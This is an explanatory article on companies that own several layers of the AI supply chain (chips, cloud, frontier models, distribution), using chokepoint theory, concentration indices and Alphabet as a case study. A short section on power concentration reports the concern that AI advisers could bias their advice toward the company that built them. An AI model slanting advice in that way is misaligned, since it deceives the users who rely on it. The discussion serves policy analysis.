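# Companies that own AI chips, cloud, frontier models and consumer distribution at once

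## The layers of AI and the idea of a chokepoint

An artificial intelligence (AI) service such as a chatbot is the last link in a supply chain. Companies design the chips that do the arithmetic, run the data centres that house them, train the model, and own the phone, app or website through which people reach it. The industry calls this chain the AI stack and each link a layer. Many companies work in only one layer. A few large technology companies now work in several, and Alphabet, the parent company of Google, has a working business in all of them, which makes it a full-stack company. Economists' older term for owning successive links in a supply chain is vertical integration.

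Firms, governments and citizens increasingly rely on AI, and whoever controls something others rely on can set conditions. Much of the debate about power in AI has therefore been a search for the chokepoint, the one layer that everybody else depends on. People looking for it have assumed that different companies held different layers. A company that holds every layer complicates the search, and also raises the question of who outside the company could still stop it.

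### One question, from the phone to the chip

Suppose someone opens ChatGPT on an iPhone and asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. Apple made the phone and its operating system, and runs the App Store that supplied the app. The app belongs to OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT. It sends the question, along with the earlier part of the conversation, to one of OpenAI's models. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which OpenAI has adjusted by training on text and other data. The software splits the question into fragments of words, called tokens, and uses the weights to compute a likely next token, then the one after that, until the answer is complete.

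The computing happens in data centres, which OpenAI has mostly relied on other companies to provide. Microsoft was its main host for years; Oracle and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, have since taken a share. The model's weights sit in the memory of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia designs most of the GPUs that AI companies use. So answering a question about a carpet has relied on Apple, OpenAI, a cloud company and Nvidia, and each of them had some ability to refuse.

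A user could also ask Gemini, Google's chatbot, the same question about the carpet on one of Google's Pixel phones. Google makes the phone and its Android operating system, runs the app store, wrote the app, trained the model, operates the data centre and designed the chip, which it calls a tensor processing unit (TPU). The answer may be much the same, but almost no outside company could interrupt it, except in the layers beneath the chip.

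### Four layers and what lies beneath them

The two journeys pass through four layers. Chips are the processors that train and run models. Cloud companies build data centres and rent out the computing inside them. Those that do this at the largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. The model layer consists of developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the best available capability. Distribution covers the devices, apps and default settings through which a model reaches its users.

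Other writers divide the chain differently. Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, count five layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models and applications. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, also counts five, but he leaves out data and puts energy at the bottom, below chips, data centres, models and applications. Quartz reported this "five-layer cake" from his appearance at Davos. The differences matter less than they seem to. Training data is indispensable, but developers mostly gather or license it themselves, and few people control it as a separate business that could cut everyone off. "Applications" is broader than distribution, since it includes every hospital scheduling tool built on somebody's model. Distribution is the more useful category for questions about power, because the owner of a phone's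 operating system stands between the user and all the applications.

Even a company that owns all four layers buys several inputs from others. Google and Nvidia design chips but leave their manufacture, called fabrication, largely to TSMC of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced processors. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and the only supplier of machines for the finest patterns is ASML, a Dutch company. AI chips also need fast memory close to the processor, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) lists the places where these suppliers are based (the United States, Taiwan, Korea and the Netherlands), along with China, as home to the largest AI firms.

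Electricity is another possible chokepoint. Huang has called energy the "binding constraint" on AI, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang outlines world's most expensive 5-layer cake*. Nvidia sells chips, so he has some interest in placing the shortage elsewhere, but data centres cannot run without power.

### What makes a chokepoint

The modern idea of an economic chokepoint comes from the study of international relations. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) set out to explain how the United States could punish foreign companies that had no presence on its soil. They argued that the networks of the world economy had grown a few hubs through which most traffic passes, although globalisation was supposed to spread power thinly by making everybody depend on everybody. These hubs can form without anyone planning them. A newcomer gains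 most by joining the hub that others already use, and leaving it makes sense only if many users leave together, so an early lead tends to last. Businesses build the hubs for efficiency or profit, but a state with legal authority over a hub can later use it to watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect after Jeremy Bentham's prison design, or to cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

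Their best example is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send one another payment instructions. A group of European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by a single New York bank. In 1997 the European Commission found SWIFT to be a monopoly and required it to admit more members, which made it even more central. By 2016 it linked some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Once nearly every large bank used SWIFT, the United States and its allies could together shut a country's banks out of much of world finance, as they did to Iran's in 2012.

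The internet was a different case. American companies and cables carried so much of the traffic that Washington could watch it, but American law did not let the government order other countries off the network. In Farrell and Newman's account, using a chokepoint therefore requires both control of a hub and institutions that permit such use.

Edward Fishman, a former American sanctions official, has since tightened the test in *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026). He argues that a chokepoint requires a dominant share held by one country or a close alliance, no short-term substitutes, and the ability to hurt the target far more than oneself. Medical masks failed the second condition. The United States bought roughly three-quarters of its masks from China when the Covid-19 pandemic began, and Chinese export curbs emptied American shelves, but within a year American factories had quadrupled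 their output of N95 masks. Canada's exports to the United States fail the third condition because, although blocking them would raise American petrol and electricity prices, Canada could not quickly sell them elsewhere. Chinese rare earths meet all three conditions. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting them in 2024, while American government researchers estimate that losing 30 per cent of the supply of just one, neodymium, would cost the American economy more than $600 billion.

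The idea of a chokepoint can be applied to companies as well as countries. A company holds a chokepoint when it controls a supply that others need and cannot soon replace, and when it can withhold that supply. All three conditions are matters of degree, and the time needed to find a replacement is especially important. A rival chip that will arrive in three years is little help to a developer that has to train a model this year. A supplier that depends on selling to everybody loses revenue when it turns a customer away, but it loses almost nothing if other customers are waiting to buy. A contract or competition law may also forbid the refusal.

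Applying the conditions also requires identifying who holds the chokepoint. Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips, but since 2022 the American government has restricted which of them may go to China, while Nvidia's chief executive has argued for selling more. In that dispute, the government held the chokepoint and used it by restricting Nvidia's sales.

Whether cloud computing is a chokepoint also depends on who might cut off access. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle together hold over 70 per cent of the world market, by Fishman's figures. A start-up that falls out with one of them can try the other three, but a European ministry that fears an American order cannot escape that risk by switching among them, because all four are subject to American law.

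Using a chokepoint also weakens it. After the United States shut Russian firms out of parts of its financial system in 2014, China built its own payment network, which Fishman describes as insurance against the same treatment. The network now has about 1,700 participating institutions, far fewer than SWIFT. In *The Weaponized World Economy*, published in Foreign Affairs, Farrell and Newman warned that other powers now have their own chokepoints to use against the United States.

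### Where the power sits

People who ask which layer of AI confers the most power usually settle on chips and computing, model development, or distribution. The argument for chips and computing is that every developer needs them to train and run a model, the supply is easy to count and to refuse, and a buyer who is refused cannot build a replacement in a year or two. The argument for model developers is that everybody wants the model, and that a developer whose AI could take over AI research might pull so far ahead that suppliers and distributors would have little bargaining power. The argument for distribution is that most people use what is already on the screen, so if several models are about equally good, the company that chooses which of them a billion people meet first can make the developers compete for the place. Farrell and Newman had noted the general tendency of network effects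 to leave one or a few businesses with most of the relationships with end users, and with the profits and power that follow. The argument for chips and computing is strongest if computing is scarce, the one for model developers if one model is far better than the rest, and the one for distribution if the models are much alike.

In this debate, "power" can mean power over prices or power over political decisions. A company has power over prices when it can charge more, or offer worse terms, without losing its customers, and competition law exists largely to deal with this. It has power over political decisions when it can change what a government does or what citizens know when they vote. A company may have a lot of one kind and little of the other.

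### Power concentration

When writers on AI risk speak of power concentration, they mean political power. The term ordinarily means that a small group gains so much control that others lose their say in decisions that bind them, but the recent literature is mostly about extreme cases. In December 2025, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, described extreme power concentration to the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi as a state in which a small elite has de facto control over the world's political and economic decisions.

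Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026) starts from Max Weber's idea of power as the ability to get one's way over the resistance of others. It counts concentration as extreme only when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire the power, they use it to severely disempower most people, and the result entrenches itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. This definition is demanding enough to exclude a company that owned every layer and overcharged all its customers, or one that a court could still break up.

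Companies as well as governments could use AI to concentrate power, partly because of what companies sell. Stead and Hobbs point out that if governments and industries come to depend on one actor's computing, models or AI services, that actor can dictate terms and resist regulation. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar adds that a developer might turn a lead in automated research into a lasting monopoly and enormous wealth, and that AI advisers could bias their advice in favour of the company that built them.

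She also argues that large undertakings have always required the consent of many people, some of whom may object, leak or leave. Amazon needs about 1.5 million people to operate, and the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak. A company that can do the work with AI systems needs the consent of fewer people.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described his own industry as a risk. In an essay quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that AI companies control large data centres, train frontier models and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, whom they could try to influence. These activities span three of the four layers. Fortune (2026) reported that he later told an interviewer he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that had come about "almost by accident".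 His warning carries some weight because it runs against his own interest, though appearing so powerful may also help his company's standing.

Hadshar herself calls several of the economic routes speculative. Research automation may yield only a small lead, competition may keep good models in many hands, and the people who now hold power, including voters, will resist losing it. No company today earns as much as one per cent of world output. The case for worrying about companies therefore depends on how much of the AI supply chain one company can come to hold, and how many others will by then be unable to do without it.

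## What it means to hold a layer, and how to measure it

How much of the AI supply chain one company can hold depends on what counts as holding. If any business in a layer were enough, nearly every large technology company would hold most of them. Four tests separate the cases:

1. Self-supply: the company meets its own needs in the layer.
2. Independence: it could go on doing so if outsiders refused to deal with it.
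3. Dependence of others: outsiders use what the company supplies and could not soon replace it.
4. Quality: its product is at or near the best available.

Self-supply and independence protect a company from other companies' chokepoints. If others depend on the company, it holds a chokepoint itself. Quality affects how long these advantages last. Customers leave a product that falls behind, and a company that keeps using its own inferior product weakens whatever it builds on top.

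### Some hard cases

Google designs its TPUs with help from the chip company Broadcom, and TSMC makes them. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that TPUs provide most of Google's AI computing capacity. Google therefore comes close to supplying itself, but it still buys Nvidia's chips in large numbers. One analyst whom Epoch AI quotes thinks this is because Google cannot get enough TPUs.

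Google fails the independence test because TSMC could stop supplying new TPUs. A company that buys finished chips from Nvidia is worse off, since either Nvidia or TSMC could cut off its supply. By designing its own chips, Google has removed one outside veto, meaning an outside party's ability to stop the company by refusing to supply, host or distribute. Applied strictly, the test would leave nobody holding the chip layer, since even TSMC needs ASML's machines. It is more useful to count the outsiders with a veto and ask whether they have any reason to use it.

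Whether others depend on TPUs is a newer question. For years outsiders could only rent them through Google's cloud, and most could use Nvidia chips instead. In late 2025 and early 2026 Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates that the deliveries planned for 2026 would give Anthropic between 10 and 20 per cent of that year's TPU production. A customer that orders on that scale cannot replace its supplier in a few months, although Anthropic also rents computing from Amazon.

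A company can have a good model without having any hold over other businesses in the model layer. Suppose it trains a model for its own search engine and sells access to no one. No AI lab can cut it off, but withdrawing the model would not affect any other business. The developer of a popular open-weight model, which anyone may download and run, has only limited power over the companies that use it, though there may be thousands of them. It can withhold the next version but cannot take back the copies they already have.

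A company can also own data centres without holding the cloud layer. Meta owns more AI chips than Oracle, but Epoch AI noted in early 2026 that Meta had no cloud division, and it rented some computing from Google and CoreWeave. CoreWeave is nearly the reverse, since it provides computing that OpenAI relies on but depends mainly on Nvidia for chips. Microsoft and Amazon pass most of the tests in cloud computing, but their in-house model labs appear to be well behind those of Google and Meta, according to Epoch.

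Of the four tests, quality is the least suited to distribution, because a phone's operating system has no frontier in the sense that a model does. The number of users and how hard it would be for them to leave matter more.

### The index of concentration

The tests describe one company's position, but to describe a whole layer, economists usually use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. It ranges from near 0 for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with 40 per cent of the market adds 1,600 to the index, while four firms with 10 per cent each add 400 in total.

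For example, high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, has only three suppliers. The largest has about 57 per cent of the market, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a working paper by an economist at the State University of New York. If the other two have 22 and 21 per cent, the index is 57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174, the figure Akimitsu gives. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same result, here about 2.4. Since 2023, American competition authorities have treated a market as highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800, the level produced by between five and six equal firms. Their 2010 guidelines set the threshold at 2,500, or four equal firms.

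Akimitsu wanted to put every layer of AI on this one scale because specialists in chips, cloud computing and minerals each measured concentration in their own units. His figures, as of July 2026, rise steeply from models to machinery. The last column is 10,000 divided by the index.

| Layer or step | Largest share | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
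| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three largest together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Lithography for the finest patterns | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

Advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory into a working AI chip. Akimitsu concludes that the debate about competition in AI has focused on models, the least concentrated layer, while the worst bottlenecks are in places that American competition law cannot reach. For example, an American court cannot create a competitor to ASML.

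The figures for packaging and lithography are hard to dispute. Where a source groups small suppliers together, Akimitsu does not square their shares, so his results are lower bounds. The packaging index is TSMC's 90 per cent share squared, or 8,100, and would rise only to 8,200 if a single rival held the remaining 10 per cent.

The figure for models is much less reliable. It comes from one day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many models. It excludes people who open ChatGPT or Gemini directly, and developers who choose a switching service are probably the most inclined to switch. Chinese open-weight models had about 66 per cent of the activity there, which hardly resembles the market as a whole. Akimitsu labels the figure a proxy. He also reports an index of around 490 for the same layer when he counts the frontier models each company released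 in 2025 instead of how much people used them. Grouping those models by country gives a much higher index, because Chinese organisations released 48 per cent of them and American ones 41 per cent, and these two shares alone contribute nearly 4,000.

The cloud figure is also a stand-in. It measures revenue from all cloud services, including ordinary storage and web hosting, so it may be a poor guide to who can rent out large numbers of AI chips. Market researchers supplied many of the other numbers, which Akimitsu did not audit. His table also covers only two of the four main layers. It has no index for distribution, and for AI chips it gives only the leading company's share, 86 per cent. By his method, the index for chips would be at least 86², or about 7,400, which is much closer to the figure for packaging than to the one for the cloud.

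A high index does not show how a supplier could use its position. If an input accounts for 0.1 per cent of a product's cost, doubling its price raises the cost by only 0.1 per cent. Akimitsu applies this to gallium, a metal used in chips, of which China produces about 99 per cent. Gallium makes up a negligible part of a finished chip's cost, so higher prices would barely matter, but a factory that cannot get any has to stop. The danger is therefore that a supplier refuses to sell, as when China banned exports of gallium to the United States in 2024.

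### Who owns the computing

Epoch AI's estimates of who owns AI chips are a closer measure than cloud revenue of who controls the computing that AI needs. Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. To convert another chip, it divides the maximum number of 8-bit calculations the chip can perform per second by the H100's maximum. Google's seventh-generation TPU can perform about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

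On this measure, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon roughly 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. CoreWeave was next with about 850,000, followed by Elon Musk's xAI with about 550,000. Chinese companies together had bought just over 5 per cent of the total through official channels. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought another 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025.

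Companies rarely publish such numbers, so Epoch has to infer them. For Nvidia's chips, it first makes a rough estimate of the number sold from the company's revenue and typical chip prices. Nvidia has disclosed that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each buys. Epoch takes the split from outside analysts and checks it against what each company spends on equipment and buildings. Based on analysts' figures from 2024, Meta accounted for about 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales. Meta's spending then grew so quickly in 2025 that an unchanged share looked implausible, so Epoch raised it to about 13 per cent. Finally, Epoch runs the calculation many times, varying the uncertain inputs, and reports the middle result. For Google's TPUs, the result is almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 3.1 to 4.5 million.

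These methods help to explain why Epoch's published figures do not always match. Epoch put the five companies' share at over 70 per cent when it released the ownership data in April 2026, while its newsletter gave about two-thirds, up from around 60 per cent at the start of 2024. Both versions show a modest rise, and a gap of about four points is not surprising when the split between buyers rests on analysts' estimates. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world total at just over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, but if Google's 5 million are a quarter, the total must be about 20 million. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate the difference is only about three months' growth, so the earlier total may have covered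 a shorter period.

Ownership shares go out of date quickly at this rate of growth. If the rate continues through 2026, about 70 per cent of capacity at the end of the year will be newer than the estimates. A company that fails the independence test could also soon lose its lead. If a company with a quarter of the world's computing capacity received no new chips for a year, while others bought them instead, its share would fall below 8 per cent, even though its old chips still worked.

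Epoch's unit is imperfect because chips differ in memory and software as well as raw speed, and Epoch considers the conversion most accurate for training models. Its count also leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, though those two companies make far fewer than Google and Amazon do. Epoch credits rented computing to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic own almost nothing by this count. Epoch first estimated who uses the chips in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

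Akimitsu's method of squaring the ownership shares gives an index of about 1,250, well below the American threshold of 1,800. The same distribution sounds more alarming when described as five companies holding 71 per cent. The index is low because the five are separate companies and none has more than about a quarter. It doesn't account for what else each company owns.

### Sixteen companies or four

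Two hypothetical economies show why that omission matters. In the first, sixteen specialists each work in one layer and hold a quarter of it. In the second, four companies each hold a quarter of all four layers. The index for every layer in both economies is 4 × 25² = 2,500, so a regulator who examined the layers one at a time would find no difference between the two economies.

In the economy of specialists, a buyer building an AI service picks one of four chip designers, one of four clouds, one of four models and one of four distributors, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible combinations. If the four integrated companies sell only whole bundles, the buyer has four choices and cannot pair one company's excellent model with another's cheap chips. If one company refuses to sell, the buyer still has 192 combinations in the economy of specialists, but only three bundles in the integrated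 one.

Newcomers also have a harder time. In an economy of specialists, a newcomer with a better model can enter by building only the model, because the clouds and distributors have no model of their own to protect. To compete with four companies that each own every layer, the newcomer must also supply chips, a cloud and distribution, or persuade a competitor to provide them.

Much of this depends on the bundling. If the integrated companies sold each layer separately and on equal terms, the buyer could again choose from all 256 combinations. Even then, a quarrel with one company would remove a supplier from every layer and leave 81 combinations, compared with 192 in the economy of specialists. Separate sales would also leave ownership unchanged. If the four layers are equally valuable, each specialist owns 6.25 per cent of the whole economy, and a concentration index calculated across all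 the layers is 625. For the four integrated companies it is 2,500. Competition authorities would not normally make this calculation, because a phone cannot replace a data centre and the two therefore belong to different markets. The calculation is more relevant to political power, since a company can use money and influence from one layer to support its position in another.

The actual industry lies somewhere between these economies. The large cloud companies sell access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic alongside their own, and Google is supplying TPUs to a competing developer even though it holds all four layers itself. Measuring how closely the layers are tied therefore requires knowing which companies supply which others.

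*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) begins to collect that information. It starts from 36 model developers, uses automated searches to find news articles, press releases and company blogs published since November 2022, and uses a language model to extract the relationships they describe. The resulting network covers more than 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations, and records who supplies, finances, owns or competes with whom. In this network, a company can be another's supplier in one deal and its customer in the next. Money can also travel in a circle, as when one company invests in a second, which invests in a third, which invests in the first. Market shares for each layer don't show these ties. The network misses private deals that public documents omit, and its coverage is best around model developers because the search began with them. A company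 may therefore look central partly because journalists write about it often.

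## Alphabet, which holds all four layers

Alphabet is the closest real equivalent to one of those four integrated companies. Its revenue grew by 25 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credited a "deep full stack approach", according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Investors still sold the shares that evening because search advertising had slowed and the company was spending more cash than it earned. Both reactions make sense, because Alphabet has a large business in every layer but clearly leads only in distribution, and it is paying to expand all four at once.

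### Chips

Google started work on the TPU in 2013. Its engineers had calculated that if people talked to their phones for three minutes a day, speech recognition alone would double the computing in its data centres. The first chips went into service in 2015, and Google announced them in 2016.

Running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor repeatedly fetches numbers from memory, multiplies them and stores the result, and the fetching takes more time and energy than the multiplying. Google's first TPU had 65,536 multipliers arranged in a square, each passing its result directly to a neighbour, so the chip accessed memory far less often. It could only run trained models. The second generation, in 2017, could also train them, and Google began renting TPUs to cloud customers the following year.

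Training and running a model now make different demands on a chip. Training keeps thousands of chips calculating in step for weeks, so it depends most on how fast they calculate and exchange data. A chip that answers users has to read a stored record of the whole conversation for every new token, and it is often held up by memory. Google's eighth generation of TPUs, released in 2026, therefore has one chip for training, the TPU 8t, and another with more memory for running models, the 8i. The news site Asianet Newsable described two variants that Google added later. The 8tx protects private data while the chip is working on it, for government agencies and regulated companies. The 8i Max joins two 8i chips in one package, for AI agents that work through long documents, large codebases or videos. Google had never before released four TPU systems in one year, according to the Israeli news site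 ynet.

Google has also been adding design partners alongside Broadcom, which has long helped with TPUs. In August 2026, Google agreed to develop custom chips for TPU systems with Marvell, another chip designer. The deal included a warrant to buy up to $12.2 billion of shares, Hart (2026) reported in *Google Commits $12.2B to Marvell for Custom Silicon*. AMD may help design the next TPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly taps AMD to design next-generation TPU*. That chip could include ordinary processor cores beside the TPU to speed up reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Having several partners could let Google continue if one of them left. However, none of the three manufactures advanced processors, so the new partners don't reduce Google's dependence on TSMC.

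Google now sells TPUs as well as renting them out. In April 2026 Pichai said that selected customers would be able to buy them for their own data centres (Morelli, 2026). Google recorded its first revenue from these sales in the second quarter. It sells complete systems that include storage, networking and software as well as chips. Nearly 100 customers now use TPUs, including AI laboratories, trading firms and retailers.

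Software had kept many other customers away from TPUs. Most developers write their AI programs with PyTorch, a free toolkit that Meta created in 2016 and designed around Nvidia's chips. Wheatley (2026) notes in *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold* that, by some accounts, more than 85 per cent of AI applications use it. In October 2026 Google published TorchTPU, a version of PyTorch that lets developers move existing programs to TPUs by changing a few settings. Amazon released a similar tool for its own chips the same week. Such tools should bring Google more customers, but they also make it easier for those customers to leave, since their programs are not tied to TPUs.

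Google's chips do best on the test of self-supply but still fail the test of independence because of TSMC's veto. Other companies' dependence on TPUs is growing quickly, though it is concentrated in a few AI laboratories. Quality is harder to judge from outside. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told the Financial Times that only Nvidia also has both AI chips and the integrated software for them, according to Hwang of the Korean outlet Digital Today. But Kurian is selling the product. Anthropic and OpenAI's use of TPUs is stronger evidence, since both have good reason not to enrich a competitor, though they may use them partly because they cannot get enough Nvidia chips.

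### Cloud

Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion. Earlier in the year the company had expected cloud revenue of more than $70 billion for all of 2026, a figure it passed in nine months.

Google's share of the cloud market has risen from 7 to 14 per cent in the eight years since Kurian joined, according to Hwang, but the company ranks third, behind Amazon and Microsoft. Most customers who fell out with Google could therefore find another host, although moving a large company's data and software can take years.

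The backlog, the value of signed contracts that Google has yet to fulfil, is a better guide to how many customers will stay. CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reported that it stood at $561 billion in October 2026 and that Google expects to turn more than 55 per cent of it into revenue within two years. Existing contracts alone would then bring in about $39 billion a quarter, more than the division earns now.

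The backlog has weaknesses too. It nearly doubled in the first three months of 2026, to more than $460 billion, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). Such a large jump probably reflects a few enormous contracts, whose value depends on the customers' ability to pay. Kurian has warned that OpenAI and Anthropic lose billions of dollars a year and rely on private investors whose money is running short, which puts the technology companies that depend on them at risk. He meant Google's competitors, but Anthropic is also one of Google's largest chip customers. Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake, accounts for $16.8 billion of the backlog, according to an Alphabet quarterly filing cited in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

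Demand has outgrown Google's own data centres, so the company rents capacity from other firms, including SpaceX, to serve large customers.

### Gemini

Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI lab, develops the Gemini models. Google launched Argon, the first fourth-generation model, in autumn 2026, with limited capacity to serve it. On 28 October, hours before publishing its quarterly results, it announced Carbon, which Pichai called its strongest model. Carbon has advanced cybersecurity abilities, and Google offered it first to trusted cyber defenders, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). A third model, Hydrogen, runs 2.5 times as fast as its predecessor, and Google offers it free in Search and the Gemini app, ynet reported.

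Carbon ranked first on one AI index, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026), and Pichai told investors that Google was "leading at the frontier". But some assessments earlier in the year had put Google behind OpenAI and Anthropic in chatbots and coding tools, and CNA described the timing of the Carbon announcement as an attempt to counter the perception that Google was losing the race. Analysts at the investment research firm Bernstein asked whether Google had rushed the release to distract from weak financial results and whether the models were ready for business customers. Ranking first on one index in the week of release is little evidence of a lasting lead. Gemini is at or near the frontier, but its exact rank changes with every release.

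With Gemini, Google easily passes the tests of self-supply and independence, because it runs the model throughout its own products and no outside laboratory could take it away. How much others depend on Gemini is less clear. By October 2026, Google's own models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for outside developers through an application programming interface (API), more than four times as many as a year earlier. Many developers could switch to a comparable model with modest changes to their programs, but businesses that have built Gemini into their daily work would find switching harder.

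### Distribution

Distribution is Alphabet's strongest layer. In October 2024 Pichai told investors that seven of its products each had more than two billion monthly users: Search, YouTube, Android, Chrome, Gmail, Maps and the Play app store. All seven already used Gemini. Google also sells Gmail to companies and schools as part of Workspace, its set of office programs.

The newer AI products have grown quickly on top of these. AI Overviews, the written summaries that Google puts above its search results, have more than 2.5 billion monthly users. AI Mode, which turns the search engine into something like a chatbot, passed one billion in about a year, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. The Gemini app reached one billion in October 2026. Someone who searches for a plumber and sees a summary has used AI Overviews without asking for AI.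 The Gemini app's billion users are better evidence that people want the product, because opening the app is more of a choice, although many Android phones come with it installed.

Google has less independence on iPhones, where Apple sets the rules, although Apple has agreed to use Gemini for its own assistant. Google is also trying to secure a place on the next kind of device. According to ynet, it has begun taking orders in the United States and South Korea for smart glasses with Gemini built in, developed with Samsung and two eyewear brands.

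Many businesses depend on Google's distribution. Shops advertise in its search results, publishers rely on it for readers, and app developers need the Play store to reach most Android users. Individuals can switch browsers or search engines in a minute, but few do, and moving years of email, photos and purchases off an Android phone takes much longer. American courts have found that Google broke competition law to protect parts of this position.

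### How the layers help one another

Chip designers work years ahead, so a company that sells to many customers has to guess what future models will need. Google's chip designers can ask the people planning the next Gemini. Having separate chips for training (the 8t) and for answering questions (the 8i) suits a company that knows how much of each it will do.

Google may follow with a more extreme design. It is reportedly developing a chip that builds information from Gemini into the silicon itself, according to Hess (2026), in *Google developing 'frozen' chip that embeds Gemini models for efficiency gains*. Much of the work an ordinary chip does is moving a model's weights from memory to the parts that do the arithmetic. Building the weights into the circuit largely removes that work, but the owner can no longer run any model they like on the chip. Such a chip is worth making only for a company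 that will run the same model on an enormous scale for many months. An independent chip company could hardly risk making one without a large order from the model's developer, whereas Google would be its own customer.

Owning several layers also lets Google keep more of what customers pay. Kurian told the Financial Times that Google does not have to hand 80 per cent of each dollar of revenue to suppliers of models or chips. He has a commercial interest in promoting that figure, and Google does pay Broadcom, TSMC and memory makers. But a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's chips to run another company's model also has to pay Nvidia and the model's developer, each of which adds its own profit margin.

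Advertising brought in $82 billion in the third quarter, 64 per cent of Alphabet's revenue, and would have done so even if Gemini had earned nothing. Google can therefore give Hydrogen away, while OpenAI and Anthropic must charge for their models or persuade investors to cover the losses.

Google can put a finished model straight into products people already use, such as Search, whereas a start-up with an equally good model would have to persuade people to try it. According to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, Pichai said on the October earnings call that teams working on Chrome, advertising and Search had used Argon to ship 35 per cent more code with 30 per cent fewer errors. These are Google's own measurements, so they need some caution. The models also generated more than 1.5 billion images, texts and other items for Google's advertisers in the third quarter, according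 to AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter*.

### How the layers compete

Google can use the same chips to train the next Gemini, answer search queries or serve paying outside customers, but it does not have enough for all three. When an analyst asked in July 2026 how the company divides them, managers answered that frontier model development comes first and that Search, YouTube and Cloud share the rest, according to Statementdog's transcript of the call, *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). The same month, Pichai said that Gemini's next leap depended on much larger base models, as The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building* (2026) reported. A base model is the product of the first and usually most expensive stage of training, so frontier model development will soon need even more chips.

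Google's stated order of priority can be hard to keep once it has signed contracts. An outside customer that has paid for chips can sue if they do not arrive, while a team inside Google can only complain to its managers. Outside customers may therefore have the strongest claim when chips run short, even though they officially have the lowest priority.

Anthropic is the most important outside customer for Google's TPUs. In October 2025 Google announced a partnership to supply it with a million of them (TipRanks, *Alphabet says seeing AI deliver real results across the company*). Google could have used those chips to train or run Gemini, which competes with Anthropic's Claude for the same business customers.

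Google also owns part of Anthropic. Court filings made public in March 2025 put its stake at 14 per cent, with no voting rights and no board seat. Anthropic has raised far more money since, so the percentage has probably changed. Alphabet recorded an $8.7 billion loss on its shareholdings in the third quarter of 2026, which CNBC attributed to its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic, according to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026).

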